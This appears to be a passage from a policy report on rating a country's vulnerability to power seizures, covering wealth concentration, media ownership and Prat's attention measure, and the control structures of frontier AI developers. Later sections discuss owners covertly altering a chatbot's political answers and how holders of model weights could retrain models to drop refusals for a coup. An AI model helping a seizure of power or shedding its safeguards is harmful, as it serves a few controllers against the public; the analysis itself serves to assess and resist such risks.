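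The usual reply is that wealth has no political effect until its owner uses it to obtain votes, force or administration, which other people can refuse to provide. Gingrich lost the nomination despite his backer's money. Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecom billionaire, became prime minister of Thailand, and Kalyanpur's *The Price of Power* reports that 13 of the country's 100 richest people were part of his administration. His coalition had money and votes, but generals with far smaller incomes commanded the troops, and the army removed him in 2006.

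Research on ordinary policy also suggests that the rich get their way less often than their wealth implies. *When Do the Rich Win* finds that wealthier Americans prevail over the middle class only 53 percent of the time. But the study's "rich" are mostly well-off households, not billionaires, and influence over everyday legislation is a poor guide to influence in a coup. HuffPost cites other research by Page and Martin Gilens that found the average citizen had almost no influence on the policies the rich care about most.

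The reply is stronger for seizures of power. Sweden's rich score higher on the index than the Emirates' rich, but a Swedish billionaire who wanted to close parliament would find few soldiers or officials to hire. The ratio measures how much someone could offer, so an analyst also needs evidence on whether soldiers and officials would accept.

### Who can take the fortune away

Suppose ten people other than the leader each own 4 percent of a country's wealth. Whether their wealth restrains the leader depends on whether he can take it from them.

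If courts protect property, wealthy owners are independent of the leader. Someone with $4 billion who gives $50 million to the opposition risks only the $50 million. These owners can pay for lawyers, rival candidates and strike funds, so the leader has to bargain with them. Independence makes resistance possible but does not guarantee it, since owners may still choose to support the leader or even finance a coup.

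If the leader can confiscate fortunes, and there is a 90 percent chance that he will punish a donor this way, the same donation carries an additional expected loss of about $3.6 billion. Ten owners acting together might be able to stop him, but each would prefer someone else to go first, much like officers waiting to see whether a coup succeeds. In Russia, police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man and a funder of opposition parties, in 2003. The state broke up his oil company, and other wealthy Russians could see what could happen to them if they opposed the government. The leader can also demand money from such owners for his own projects, so their fortunes strengthen him even though they are not in his name.

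A leader usually needs prosecutors, tax inspectors and judges to confiscate private fortunes, so one who can do it already controls parts of the state. A rating that includes both his control of the courts and how easily he can confiscate fortunes may count some of that power twice.

If the leader himself owns the 40 percent, he can pay a presidential guard or buy legislators' votes without threatening anyone, even if parliament refuses him a budget. The ten largest fortunes add up to at least as much as before, but one person decides how to spend most of the money.

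A leader may also control wealth that belongs to the state. Suppose personal wealth totals 300, of which the top 1 percent own 27 percent, or 81. Suppose also that the ruler can spend a state investment fund of 100 as he likes. He then controls 25 percent of the combined total, more than the roughly 20 percent that the whole top 1 percent own. The published top share would still be 27 percent, because Gómez-Carrera and colleagues keep public wealth separate from personal wealth. The danger depends on how freely the ruler can spend the fund as well as on its size. Norway has one of the largest state funds in the world, but its prime minister cannot spend it without parliament's approval.

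### Billionaires who hold or seek office

A billionaire who takes office no longer has to persuade a politician to act on his behalf. Krcmaric and colleagues found that 242 of 2,072 people on the Forbes list, or 11.7 percent, had held or sought a formal political position, and all but eight of them had held one. Including another 89 people with informal roles, such as seats on advisory councils, would raise the share to more than 15 percent. The count leaves out 37 people who were in politics before they became rich, although some of them may have owed their fortunes to the state.

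Billionaires won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered, or 80 percent. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that these candidates do well because they can pay for expensive campaigns and many own media companies. They may also run mainly when they expect to win, so the figure does not show the effect of money on a candidate's chances.

About 29 percent of billionaires in autocracies enter politics, compared with 5 percent in democracies and 3.7 percent in the United States. A high rate can mean that the rich control the government or that they are afraid of it. Krcmaric and colleagues think that many billionaires in autocracies enter politics to protect their wealth, and a seat in a powerless legislature can be a way to show loyalty to the ruler. Billionaires in democracies have less need of office because they can influence politics in less visible ways.

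The sample comes from the 2017 Forbes list, according to Good Authority, so it misses people who have become billionaires since. K24 Digital's *Study* describes a newer count by the charity Oxfam, which found that 74 of 2,027 billionaires, or 3.6 percent, held executive or legislative posts in 2023. Oxfam counted people in office in a single year, while Krcmaric and colleagues counted anyone who had ever held or sought a post, so the difference between 3.6 percent and their 11.7 percent is not evidence of a decline. Oxfam divided 3.6 percent by 0.0009 percent, its estimate for the average citizen, to get its widely quoted claim that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely to hold office.

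### What to record besides the share

Liquidity matters because a seizure of power can be over in days. If an owner's $10 billion fortune consists of $9.5 billion in shares of his own company and $500 million in cash, he can spend only the cash immediately. Selling a large block of shares quickly would attract attention and lower their price, and a bank could refuse to lend against them.

*Distribution of household wealth in line with national accounts*, an OECD study of 22 countries, finds that financial assets drive wealth inequality while housing reduces it. The kind of asset also affects what an owner can do without spending anything. Shares with control rights in a news outlet or an AI company can give their owner influence over the public or important technology that a block of flats of equal value would not. Voting rights may differ from the owner's financial stake, so a rich list's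 estimate of a fortune doesn't show who controls the company.

Dependence on state favor is harder to measure, because a government can ruin an owner without confiscating anything. Oxfam's *Resisting the rule of the rich* cites Aliko Dangote, Africa's richest man, who is close to Nigeria's president and benefits from tax waivers and from tariffs that protect his near-monopoly on cement. An analyst can estimate how much of each large fortune's income depends on licenses, public contracts, tariffs and state bank loans that the government could withdraw. Assets abroad may be safer from the country's own leader, though foreign governments can freeze them.

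Collecting all this would be impractical for a country's richest 1 percent, but it is feasible for the ten or twenty largest known fortunes. If the list names the owners and their relatives, an analyst can also match it with lists of who holds other resources.

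## Media concentration in ownership and audience records

Someone planning a seizure of power, or hoping to stop one, cares more about who watches a television network and what else they watch than about the network's price. Rich lists value a network at the price it would fetch, so they are a poor guide to its political use. Researchers have compiled records of who owns news outlets, each owner's market share and, more recently, how people divide their attention among outlets.

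### Records of owners and markets

The comparison that covers the most countries is more than 20 years old. *Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) examined the largest media firms in 97 countries and found that governments or private families owned them almost everywhere. Governments owned broadcasters more often than newspapers. The data fit the theory that state ownership undermines political and economic freedom better than the theory that it corrects market failures.

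Calculating market shares takes far more work than listing owners. Noam's *Project Organization and Methodology* describes how about 60 researchers calculated the market shares of thousands of companies in 30 countries, which together have 64 percent of the world's population. Noam's *The Owners of the World's Media* reports that governments and public institutions own about a third of the major organizations, large financial firms own another third, and individuals and families own the rest. Financial firms may be more prominent in Noam's results than in the 2003 study partly because Noam includes telecom companies.

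The Global Media and Internet Concentration Project does similar work with newer figures. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Global Media and Internet Concentration*, the project's country teams all use the same market definitions, which makes their results easier to compare. The International Institute of Communications' *Introducing the Global Media and Internet Concentration Project dashboard* (2026) presents an online tool that covers some of the countries.

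For its *Media Pluralism Monitor*, the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom asks national experts about laws, markets, political interference and social inclusion, and turns their answers into risk scores from 0 to 100 percent.

| Source | Countries | Date | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djankov and colleagues | 97 | Published in 2003 | Owners of the largest media firms |
| Noam | 30 | Series of 10 to 25 years, up to the early 2010s | Market shares in 13 industries, and their owners |
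| Global Media and Internet Concentration Project | Nearly 40, with 24 on the dashboard | German report covers 2019 to 2023 | Company shares in about two dozen markets, with 15 sectors on the dashboard |
| Media Pluralism Monitor | 31, all in Europe | Released in June 2026 | Risk scores from about 200 variables |

The Monitor is the most current source, but an analyst should use its four area scores separately. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *France 2026* (2026) puts the risk to market plurality in France at 71 percent. *Serbia in “high-risk” zone for media pluralism* (2026), from the Serbian journalists' association NUNS, puts it at 74 percent in Serbia. Yet the risk to political independence is 39 percent in France and 81 percent in Serbia. A few tycoons dominate the French market, but the French government has much less influence over the media than the Serbian government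 does.

The Monitor also records some risks that are only potential. Some Nordic countries scored worse in the 2025 edition because they lacked rules on commercial interference in newsrooms, although little such interference had occurred (Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, 2025).

### Why revenue shares mislead

Revenue shows who earns money from media, including from films, sport and internet connections. Leibniz-HBI reports that the German media and communications industry grew from €120.7 billion to €137.0 billion between 2019 and 2023, mainly because of digital businesses. A company could gain a large share of that total without publishing any news, while a free radio station that many people rely on might account for very little of it.

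In *Media Power*, Prat (2015) also criticizes the usual practice of treating newspapers, radio and television as separate markets. Prat argues that these markets are too narrow, because it makes no difference to democracy whether people learn something from paper or a screen, and too broad, because much of what people watch is not news. Measured this way, US media look highly competitive, with HHIs of 545 for radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers. The industry critic Ben Bagdikian nevertheless argued that five companies dominated US media.

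Combining the markets requires weights, which are hard to justify. In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission introduced an index that weighted broadcast television at 33.8 percent, radio at 24.9 percent and newspapers at 20.2 percent, and gave equal weight to every outlet of the same kind. An appeals court struck it down for "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies."

Audience figures for each outlet, even if accurate, don't show how much the audiences overlap. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, imagine a country with 15 million voters in which a newspaper, a television channel and a website each have an audience of 5 million. Every voter might use exactly one of them, or 5 million might use all three while the other 10 million get no news at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask individuals about all the outlets they use.

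### Prat's measure of media power

Prat divides each voter's attention equally among the news sources that voter uses. If a voter uses four sources, each gets a quarter of the voter's attention, and if a voter uses only one, it gets all of it. An outlet's attention share is the average of these fractions over all voters, and an owner's attention share is the sum of the shares of all the owner's outlets.

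Suppose an election has two candidates, and an owner with attention share a uses his outlets to promote the weaker one. In the simplest version of Prat's model, he wins over a fraction a of all voters, and the rest vote as they would have done anyway. If the stronger candidate would have had a share s of the votes, that falls to (1 − a)s. The owner can force a tie when

(1 − a)s = 1/2

The stronger candidate's original lead was s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Substituting s = 1/(2(1 − a)) gives the largest lead the owner can overturn:

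Power = a/(1 − a)

Suppose 30 percent of a country's voters get all their news from free radio stations with a single owner. The other 70 percent all use the same four outlets, which have separate owners and earn much more than the radio stations from subscriptions and advertising.

| | Radio owner | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 5% | 23.75% |
| Reach (voters who use the outlet) | 30% | 70% |
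| Attention share | 30% | 17.5% |
| Largest lead the owner can overturn | 43 points | 21 points |

The radio owner has the smallest revenue and audience but the most power, because his listeners hear nothing that contradicts him. He could hold a candidate who would otherwise win 71 percent of the vote to a tie. The HHI, at about 2,280 for revenue and 2,130 for attention, would not show this power.

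### What the measure assumes about voters

The formula describes a worst case in which voters don't realize that an outlet is biased and don't leave it, rival outlets don't respond, and the owner cares only about the result, not about profits or reputation. Prat notes that a minority of Italian viewers did switch channels when Silvio Berlusconi was in power. If only a fraction v of voters are naive enough to believe biased news, va replaces a in the formula. If one voter in ten is naive, the lead that the radio owner could overturn drops from 43 points to about 3.

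The result also depends on how much voters remember. The simple formula is equivalent to assuming that each voter decides based on one randomly remembered news item. If voters instead remember everything and side with the candidate whom most items favor, the radio owner wins over only his own 30 percent, and his candidate loses. But the owner of any one of the other four outlets can decide the election if the honest outlets favor the stronger candidate by less than two to one. By reporting only items that favor the weaker candidate, that owner wins over all 70 percent of voters who use the outlet.

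Prat's full index allows for this by using, for each group of voters, the amount of memory that makes the owner most powerful. It gives the radio owner 0.43 and each of the others 0.33. An analyst should therefore look at reach as well as attention share, especially where the two rank owners differently.

Using a 2012 survey and the simple formula, Prat estimated that News Corp, then the owner of Fox News, could have overturned a lead of at most 22 percentage points, enough to reverse almost any US presidential election. The equivalent upper limits were 15 points for Comcast and 12 for Time Warner.

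### Attention in 36 countries

Kennedy and Prat applied the measure to an online survey that the Reuters Institute ran in early 2017, with more than 72,000 respondents in 36 countries. On average, the largest news organization had about 12 percent of attention, and the largest five together had about a third. Of the 88 organizations that ranked among the three most powerful in a country, 72 were mainly broadcasters and only four were purely online. Public broadcasters were among the top three in 27 countries.

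| Country | Largest news organization | Attention share | Largest lead it could overturn | HHI of attention, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | BBC | 25.1% | 34 points | 1,268 |
| Singapore | MediaCorp | 22.4% | 29 points | 1,375 |
| Sweden | SVT | 19.1% | 24 points | 1,004 |
| United States | News Corp | 10.4% | 12 points | 317 |
| Hungary | RTL | 8.1% | 9 points | 330 |
| Turkey (cities) | Doğan Media | 7.5% | 8 points | 306 |

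A rating based on these figures would treat the British and Swedish media as far more dangerous than the Turkish media, even though the Turkish government had closed more than 100 outlets after the coup attempt of July 2016. In 2018 Doğan also sold its media to Demirören, a conglomerate close to President Erdoğan. The figures treat each owner as independent. If six owners with 7 percent each all follow the president's line, they effectively have 42 percent of attention and could overturn a lead of 72 points. Prat's method allows researchers to group such owners, but the researchers have to decide which owners belong in the group.

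At least one of the published HHIs is also too high. Based on the attention shares that Kennedy and Prat report for the top three British organizations, and because all the others are smaller, the British HHI cannot exceed about 1,010. The published figure is 1,268, possibly because the power figures were squared instead of the attention shares, which would give roughly that result. Another entry gives Naver, an online company, 16.8 percent of attention in South Korea but a reach of 2.8 percent, which is impossible because an outlet's attention share cannot exceed its reach. Recalculating the index from the survey would be safer than copying it.

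The type of survey also matters a lot. The BBC's 34 points become 65 with a face-to-face survey from 2016, and News Corp's 12 points become 22 with a telephone survey from 2012. People who answer online surveys report using more sources, which reduces each source's share. They are also better educated than average, particularly in countries where many people are offline, so online surveys probably miss many voters who depend on a single source.

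### Whether owners change content and votes

Attention shares indicate what an owner could do if he tried. To learn what owners actually do and whether it works, researchers have looked for changes in ownership or access that had little to do with local politics.

*Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain 2019) compares transcripts from stations that the conservative broadcaster Sinclair bought in 2017 with those from other stations in the same markets, before and after the purchase. At the stations Sinclair bought, the share of airtime for national politics rose by about three percentage points, roughly a quarter of the average level, mostly at the expense of local politics. Coverage also moved to the right. Audiences fell slightly, so the changes were probably not just a response to viewer demand. The study did not measure votes.

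The best-known evidence on votes comes from the spread of Fox News. The channel started in 1996, and by 2000 some local cable companies carried it but others did not. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared more than 9,000 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where the channel was available. They estimated that it persuaded 3 to 28 percent of viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican, depending on how they counted the audience. The overall effect is small, but it could change the result of an election as close as that of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida.

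One channel made a much larger difference in Russia. Before the 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without its signal. Access to NTV lowered the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. Most other television favored the government, and Russian parties were new and weak, so viewers had fewer other reasons for choosing how to vote. The state-controlled company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001.

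Not every study finds an effect. Prat cites research on US newspapers from 1869 to 2004 that rules out even moderate effects on party vote shares when partisan papers opened or closed. Another study found that who owned a US newspaper had no significant effect on its political slant. Using the Fox News result as an upper limit for television and assuming no effect for print, Prat calculated that 91 percent of voters are immune to manipulation. News Corp would then have a 9 percent chance of swinging a presidential election, which is far below the worst case but still substantial influence for one company.

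The Russian result is the most relevant to a vulnerability rating. It suggests that one independent channel can considerably weaken a government that the rest of television supports, so the rating should give more weight to the loss of the last independent channel than to the loss of one among many.

### Influence without ownership

A government can influence an outlet without owning any of it. Suppose a newspaper has annual revenue of €100 million, including €20 million from state advertising, and a profit of €5 million. If the government moves its advertising elsewhere, the paper loses €15 million a year unless it cuts costs. The owner's name and market share may stay the same while the editor learns to avoid certain stories. *EU Media Freedom and Journalist Safety In Crisis In 2025* (Toth, 2026) lists politicized state advertising among the main causes of declining media freedom in the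 European Union. Direct payments are even harder to see. In the 1990s, Peru's intelligence chief secretly bribed the owners of private television channels.

Governments can also apply pressure through licenses and approvals. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, suggested that stations could face consequences over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Nexstar, a station owner that needed the commission's approval for a merger, announced that it would stop showing his program, and ABC suspended it the same day. After public protests, ABC brought it back within a week.

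Governments can also use powers over ownership to protect independent media. In December 2024 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, put the television companies TVN and Polsat on a list of strategic firms that cannot change owners without government approval. According to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, this followed speculation that Hungarian investors might buy TVN. A later government could use the same power to choose a friendly buyer.

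Buyers friendly to the government are the hardest to identify from company records. In April 2026 the European Board for Media Services, which brings together national regulators, gave a negative opinion on the sale of the Swiss publisher Ringier's Hungarian outlets to Indamedia. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom describes Indamedia as a group considered affiliated with the government. Unlike a calculation from market shares, the Board's assessment covered the wider pattern of ownership in Hungary as well as the companies' audiences.

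State Media Monitor's *Global Findings 2025* (2025) estimates the number of government-captured private outlets at 53 in 2025, up from 48 a year earlier. To find out who owns or controls a particular outlet, researchers can use the Euromedia Ownership Monitor, described in Leibniz-HBI's *Who Owns Europe’s Media?* The monitor covers more than 700 companies and 4,300 individuals in the European Union, and includes forms of control beyond legal ownership.

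### Social platforms and chatbots

In the 2017 survey, Facebook was among the three most powerful news organizations in 14 countries. Kennedy and Prat treat it as one more source, which can greatly understate its influence. Someone who reads two newspapers, but only through links on Facebook, may be counted as using three sources, each with a third of their attention. Yet Facebook can hide articles from either newspaper, or both, by changing how it ranks posts, so its potential control over what this person reads is closer to 100 percent than to 33. Researchers could correct for this by asking how people reach each source.

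A chatbot's owner can have even more control, because the chatbot writes the answer as well as selecting the sources. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without permission, and the company removed it. In May Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on X, the social platform that xAI had bought two months earlier. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to the instructions.

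Other changes were deliberate. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok the same political questions for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). By July 11, 2025, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, Musk publicly promised to fix the answer, and the next version named low birth rates instead.

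These cases show that a few people can change a chatbot's political answers. A newspaper owner who wants a different editorial line has to persuade or replace journalists, some of whom may resign or talk to competitors. At xAI, a few lines of text changed the answers a very large number of users received. Outsiders noticed the February and May changes quickly because they were crude. A slight change in which facts an answer includes would be much harder to detect, although anyone can look for one by asking the same questions before and after each update.

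None of these cases shows that the answers changed how anyone voted. A chatbot that people consult alongside seven other sources has a small attention share, just as a newspaper would. Its share would grow if people used it instead of the other sources.

### Hiding or coordinating a seizure

All of these measures concern opinion, and mostly votes. Someone seizing power may instead need to hide the attempt for a few hours, or to convince soldiers and officials that it has already succeeded, and neither requires changing anyone's political views.

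To hide an event from a person, an owner has to control every source that person uses. In the radio example, the owner of the stations could keep the arrest of judges from 30 percent of voters, at least until their neighbors told them. An owner who bought three of the other four outlets would have 52.5 percent of attention and, under the simple formula, could win any two-candidate election. But he could not hide the arrests from any of his audience as long as the fourth outlet reported them. The relevant figure is therefore the share of people who get all their news from a single owner. In the 2017 survey, about 12 percent of British respondents used no more than one source, compared with 1.4 percent of those in Turkish cities. These figures are a rough starting point, to which researchers would have to add people whose several sources all have the same owner.

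Coordination depends more on reaching many people at the same moment. Singh argues that a broadcast works in a coup because each officer knows the others are hearing it too. Weekly audience figures do not measure this simultaneous reach, and a station with few regular viewers may be enough if everyone turns to it in a crisis. Control of transmitters and mobile networks may matter more than ownership of the outlets that use them. A chatbot is poorly suited to coordination because each user gets a private answer and cannot tell what others have read.

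On the night of July 15, 2016, plotters in Turkey occupied the state broadcaster TRT and forced a presenter to read their statement. President Erdoğan then appeared by video call on CNN Türk, a private channel, and urged people to go into the streets. In the survey about six months later, no news organization in Turkey had more than 7.5 percent of attention. But during the coup attempt, Erdoğan was able to use a single private channel to show soldiers and civilians that he was still free and that the plotters had not yet won.

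## Control of domestic AI firms in company filings

The head of an AI company may be able to change more than a chatbot's political answers. If a ministry uses the company's models to process cases, or an army uses them to plan operations, whoever controls the company may also decide what those systems refuse to do and whether they keep running. The companies that matter most are the few frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Two of them, SpaceX and Anthropic, had to disclose who controls them when they sold shares to the public in 2026.

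### Four layers of control

Control of a company has at least four layers, and different people may hold each of them.

| Layer | What it allows | Usual speed | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims on profit | Receiving dividends, selling the stake at a gain | No decisions | Shareholder lists, rich lists |
| Shareholder votes | Electing directors, approving mergers | Weeks or months | Prospectuses, annual reports |
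| Board appointments | Choosing the people who hire and dismiss the chief executive | Days | Charters, trust agreements |
| Practical command | Copying or changing models, allocating computers, granting staff access | Minutes | Very little |

Practical command, the least familiar layer of control, depends on access to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the company's help, and can often retrain it to stop refusing requests. Directors may have the legal right to forbid this, but the people able to do it are the executives and engineers with access to the weights.

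The layer of control that matters most depends on how fast a seizure of power moves. Shareholders and directors have time to respond to a president who spends three years weakening the courts. If a coup is over in a weekend, the only people at the company who can affect the outcome may be those who can log in to its systems, and they need not be senior. xAI blamed one employee for the change to Grok's instructions in February 2025.

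Prospectuses describe voting rights and board seats in detail but include little about access to model weights. An analyst would have to ask each company whether an administrator needs a second person's approval to export a model, who can turn off the logs, and who can use a version without the usual refusals.

### How 13 percent of the shares becomes 60 percent of the votes

Many technology companies have two classes of shares, one with more votes than the other. Suppose a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares. Each of his shares carries ten votes, and the other 87 carry one each. He has 130 of 217 votes, or 60 percent, but receives only 13 percent of any dividend. In general, someone who owns a fraction f of the shares, with k votes each, has this fraction of the votes if all other shares carry one:

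kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If a holder's shares carry k votes each and all other shares carry one, the holder has a majority of the votes when they own more than 1/(k + 1) of the shares. With ten votes per share, just over 9 percent of the shares is enough.

If the other 87 shares all have different owners, the HHI is 256 for shares and about 3,600 for votes. A rating based on ownership stakes would treat this company as widely held, even though one person can fill every seat in an ordinary board election.

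Selling new shares can end such control. If the company issues another 100 shares with one vote each, the founder has 130 of 317 votes, or 41 percent. If the new shares carry no votes, he keeps 60 percent of the votes while his claim on profit falls to 6.5 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has issued non-voting shares for years, and SpaceX's charter allows them too.

The example closely resembles Meta. According to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of the company but controls 60 percent of the votes.

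### One controller at SpaceX

xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates the purchase to February 2026. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, as he had when xAI bought X.

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for European buyers, lists 849 million Class A shares for Musk, with one vote each, and 5.2 billion Class B shares, with ten votes each. Together these shares give him 83.6 percent of the votes after the offering. The other percentages in the prospectus imply that he owns about 46 percent of the shares.

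Other published figures for Musk's voting power differ. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives 85.1 percent before the offering. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which pension funds put it at 79 percent. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) says it will rise to 88.4 percent, although a footnote says the filing did not disclose his voting power after the offering. The differences hardly matter for a vulnerability rating because every figure is far above half.

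Musk would keep control of the board even if he lost his overall majority, provided he still held most of the Class B shares. Class B holders elect a majority of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists. Only they can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive, so, as the pension funds point out, he can't be dismissed without his own votes. The Council of Institutional Investors asked for the extra votes to expire within seven years, but the proposed rules had no time limit. The rules also required shareholders to own 3 percent of the company, about $53 billion of stock at the offer price, before they could sue on its behalf.

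Musk controls a frontier model, a social platform, about 9,600 communications satellites and the US government's main launch provider, so an analyst who lists the holders of each resource would name him several times.

### Founders and trustees at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. It has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only one of them, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). No individual holds a majority of the votes, whereas one does at SpaceX.

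The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Selling more ordinary shares does not reduce that percentage. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If they decide by simple majority, four founders are enough to control it. The founders' ordinary shares would not give them this power, because together they make up only about 9 to 13 percent of the company, depending on how many potential shares are counted. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price.

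The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, holds one Class T share. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that this share elects four of the seven directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. If they too decide by majority, three trustees can choose most of the board. The trustees cannot pass an ordinary shareholder resolution, but four founders can, and those founders can also fill the other three board seats.

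It is less clear who would win a serious conflict. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on a few issues. If he is right, the trust can restrain a founder who has lost the support of colleagues or staff, but not a company united behind its founders.

The founders may also act together more easily than seven unrelated shareholders would. They all worked at OpenAI before starting Anthropic, and two of them, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are siblings. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the requirement that its nominating committee be independent, and that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Two directors from outside the company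 make up the board's safety and risk committee.

The founders' special votes can also end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. After the transition, Anthropic cancels the Class F share and the employees' special shares. Until then, if four founders left, the remaining three could hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and two of those three could decide how to use them. A rating therefore has to record how many founders remain as well as what the charter provides.

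### A foundation in charge of OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed less because it has not yet sold shares to the public. It confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026 (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but it does not plan to list until 2027, according to *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (Hürriyet Daily News). Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself and from the conditions that state officials set for its restructuring in October 2025.

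Since then, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* names eight members of the Foundation's board, including chief executive Sam Altman. If a simple majority is enough, five of them could change the company's leadership.

At the time of the restructuring, Microsoft held a 27 percent stake, according to Fortune (2025), and the Foundation held 26 percent. Microsoft, which did not appoint the board, thus had the largest claim on OpenAI's profit. The Foundation is nevertheless rich, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a December 2026 New York Times report on the size of its assets.

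Delaware's attorney general also required OpenAI's directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when making safety and security decisions. A committee of the Foundation can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk rules would allow it. On paper, this power is a stronger check on practical command than anything in SpaceX's prospectus, because it applies to the models themselves.

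Whether the OpenAI Foundation's board restrains the company depends on the board's members. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that the boards of the Foundation and the company were virtually identical, and that their members largely defer to Altman. The Foundation's board could then have the legal power to restrain the company while one person makes most decisions. The board can also act against Altman, as it did in 2023 when it dismissed him, though it took him back within days.

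Sources disagree about whether only the Foundation can remove directors. Transformer quotes the attorney general describing the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them as exclusive. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a critical assessment of the restructuring, says that only the power to appoint is exclusive and that others can also dismiss directors. If shareholders can remove directors who block a profitable release, the Foundation's control is weaker than its appointment rights suggest.

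### Google, Mistral and DeepSeek

Alphabet owns Google's models. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held slightly more than half of the votes in recent years through shares with ten votes each, though neither has a majority alone. Since 2019, they have left the day-to-day running of the company to managers whom they could replace.

The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not listed companies. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML announced in September 2025 that it was buying about 11 percent of Mistral, but that doesn't show how the founders and other investors divide the votes. Press reports in early 2025, based on Chinese company records, put the stake of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at about 84 percent. Both figures are more than a year old and need checking before anyone uses them in a rating.

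The table compares formal control. The counts assume that the founders' joint company, the trust and the Foundation's board decide by simple majority.

| Developer | Who can decide most shareholder votes | Who chooses most of the board | Fewest people needed to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk | Musk | 1 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | 1 |
| DeepSeek | Liang, on 2025 figures | Probably Liang | Probably 1 |
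| Google (Alphabet) | Page and Brin together | Page and Brin together | 2 |
| Anthropic | Seven founders | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 3 trustees |
| OpenAI | No public breakdown | OpenAI Foundation | 5 Foundation directors |
| Mistral | No public breakdown | No public breakdown | Unknown |

The last column overstates the independence of a board whose members defer to one person. It also omits the staff who have to carry out decisions, whose refusal could matter more than a director's.

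### Many firms, few people

When OpenAI announced its confidential IPO filing, Altman argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). More companies would reduce concentration between firms, but would not necessarily change how many people inside each firm can refuse an order.

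Suppose a defense minister needs help from only one AI company with an illegal seizure of power. Each person who could approve the request has a 20 percent chance of saying yes, independently of the others.

| Market | HHI | Whose approval the minister needs | Chance that the minister finds a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with one controller | 10,000 | That person's | 20% |
| Five equal firms with one controller each | 2,000 | Any one of the five | 67% |
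| One firm with seven founders | 10,000 | Four of the seven | 3% |

The five rivals have the lowest HHI but offer the least protection, because the minister can keep asking until one of them agrees. The monopoly with seven founders is safest, but that depends on the founders judging the request separately. If the other six always vote with the chief executive, the minister's chance of success is 20 percent again.

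Competition between AI firms helps more if the threat comes from the head of one of them. If that person secretly controls one of five equally capable models, governments, soldiers and journalists can use the other four to detect or resist an attempt to seize power. Staff who resign can also go to work for another firm. If there were only one firm, no one else would have a comparable model, and stopping its head would depend entirely on the firm's internal checks.

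A rating should therefore record separately how many firms could supply the necessary systems and how many people could refuse inside each.

### Rivals that own and supply one another

The major AI developers are not fully independent of one another, because some own shares in others. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion. Google also competes with Anthropic. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale when the company went public.

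These stakes are large claims on profit but may give their holders little formal control. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. A cloud company could still influence an AI firm by deciding how much computing power to provide and at what price.

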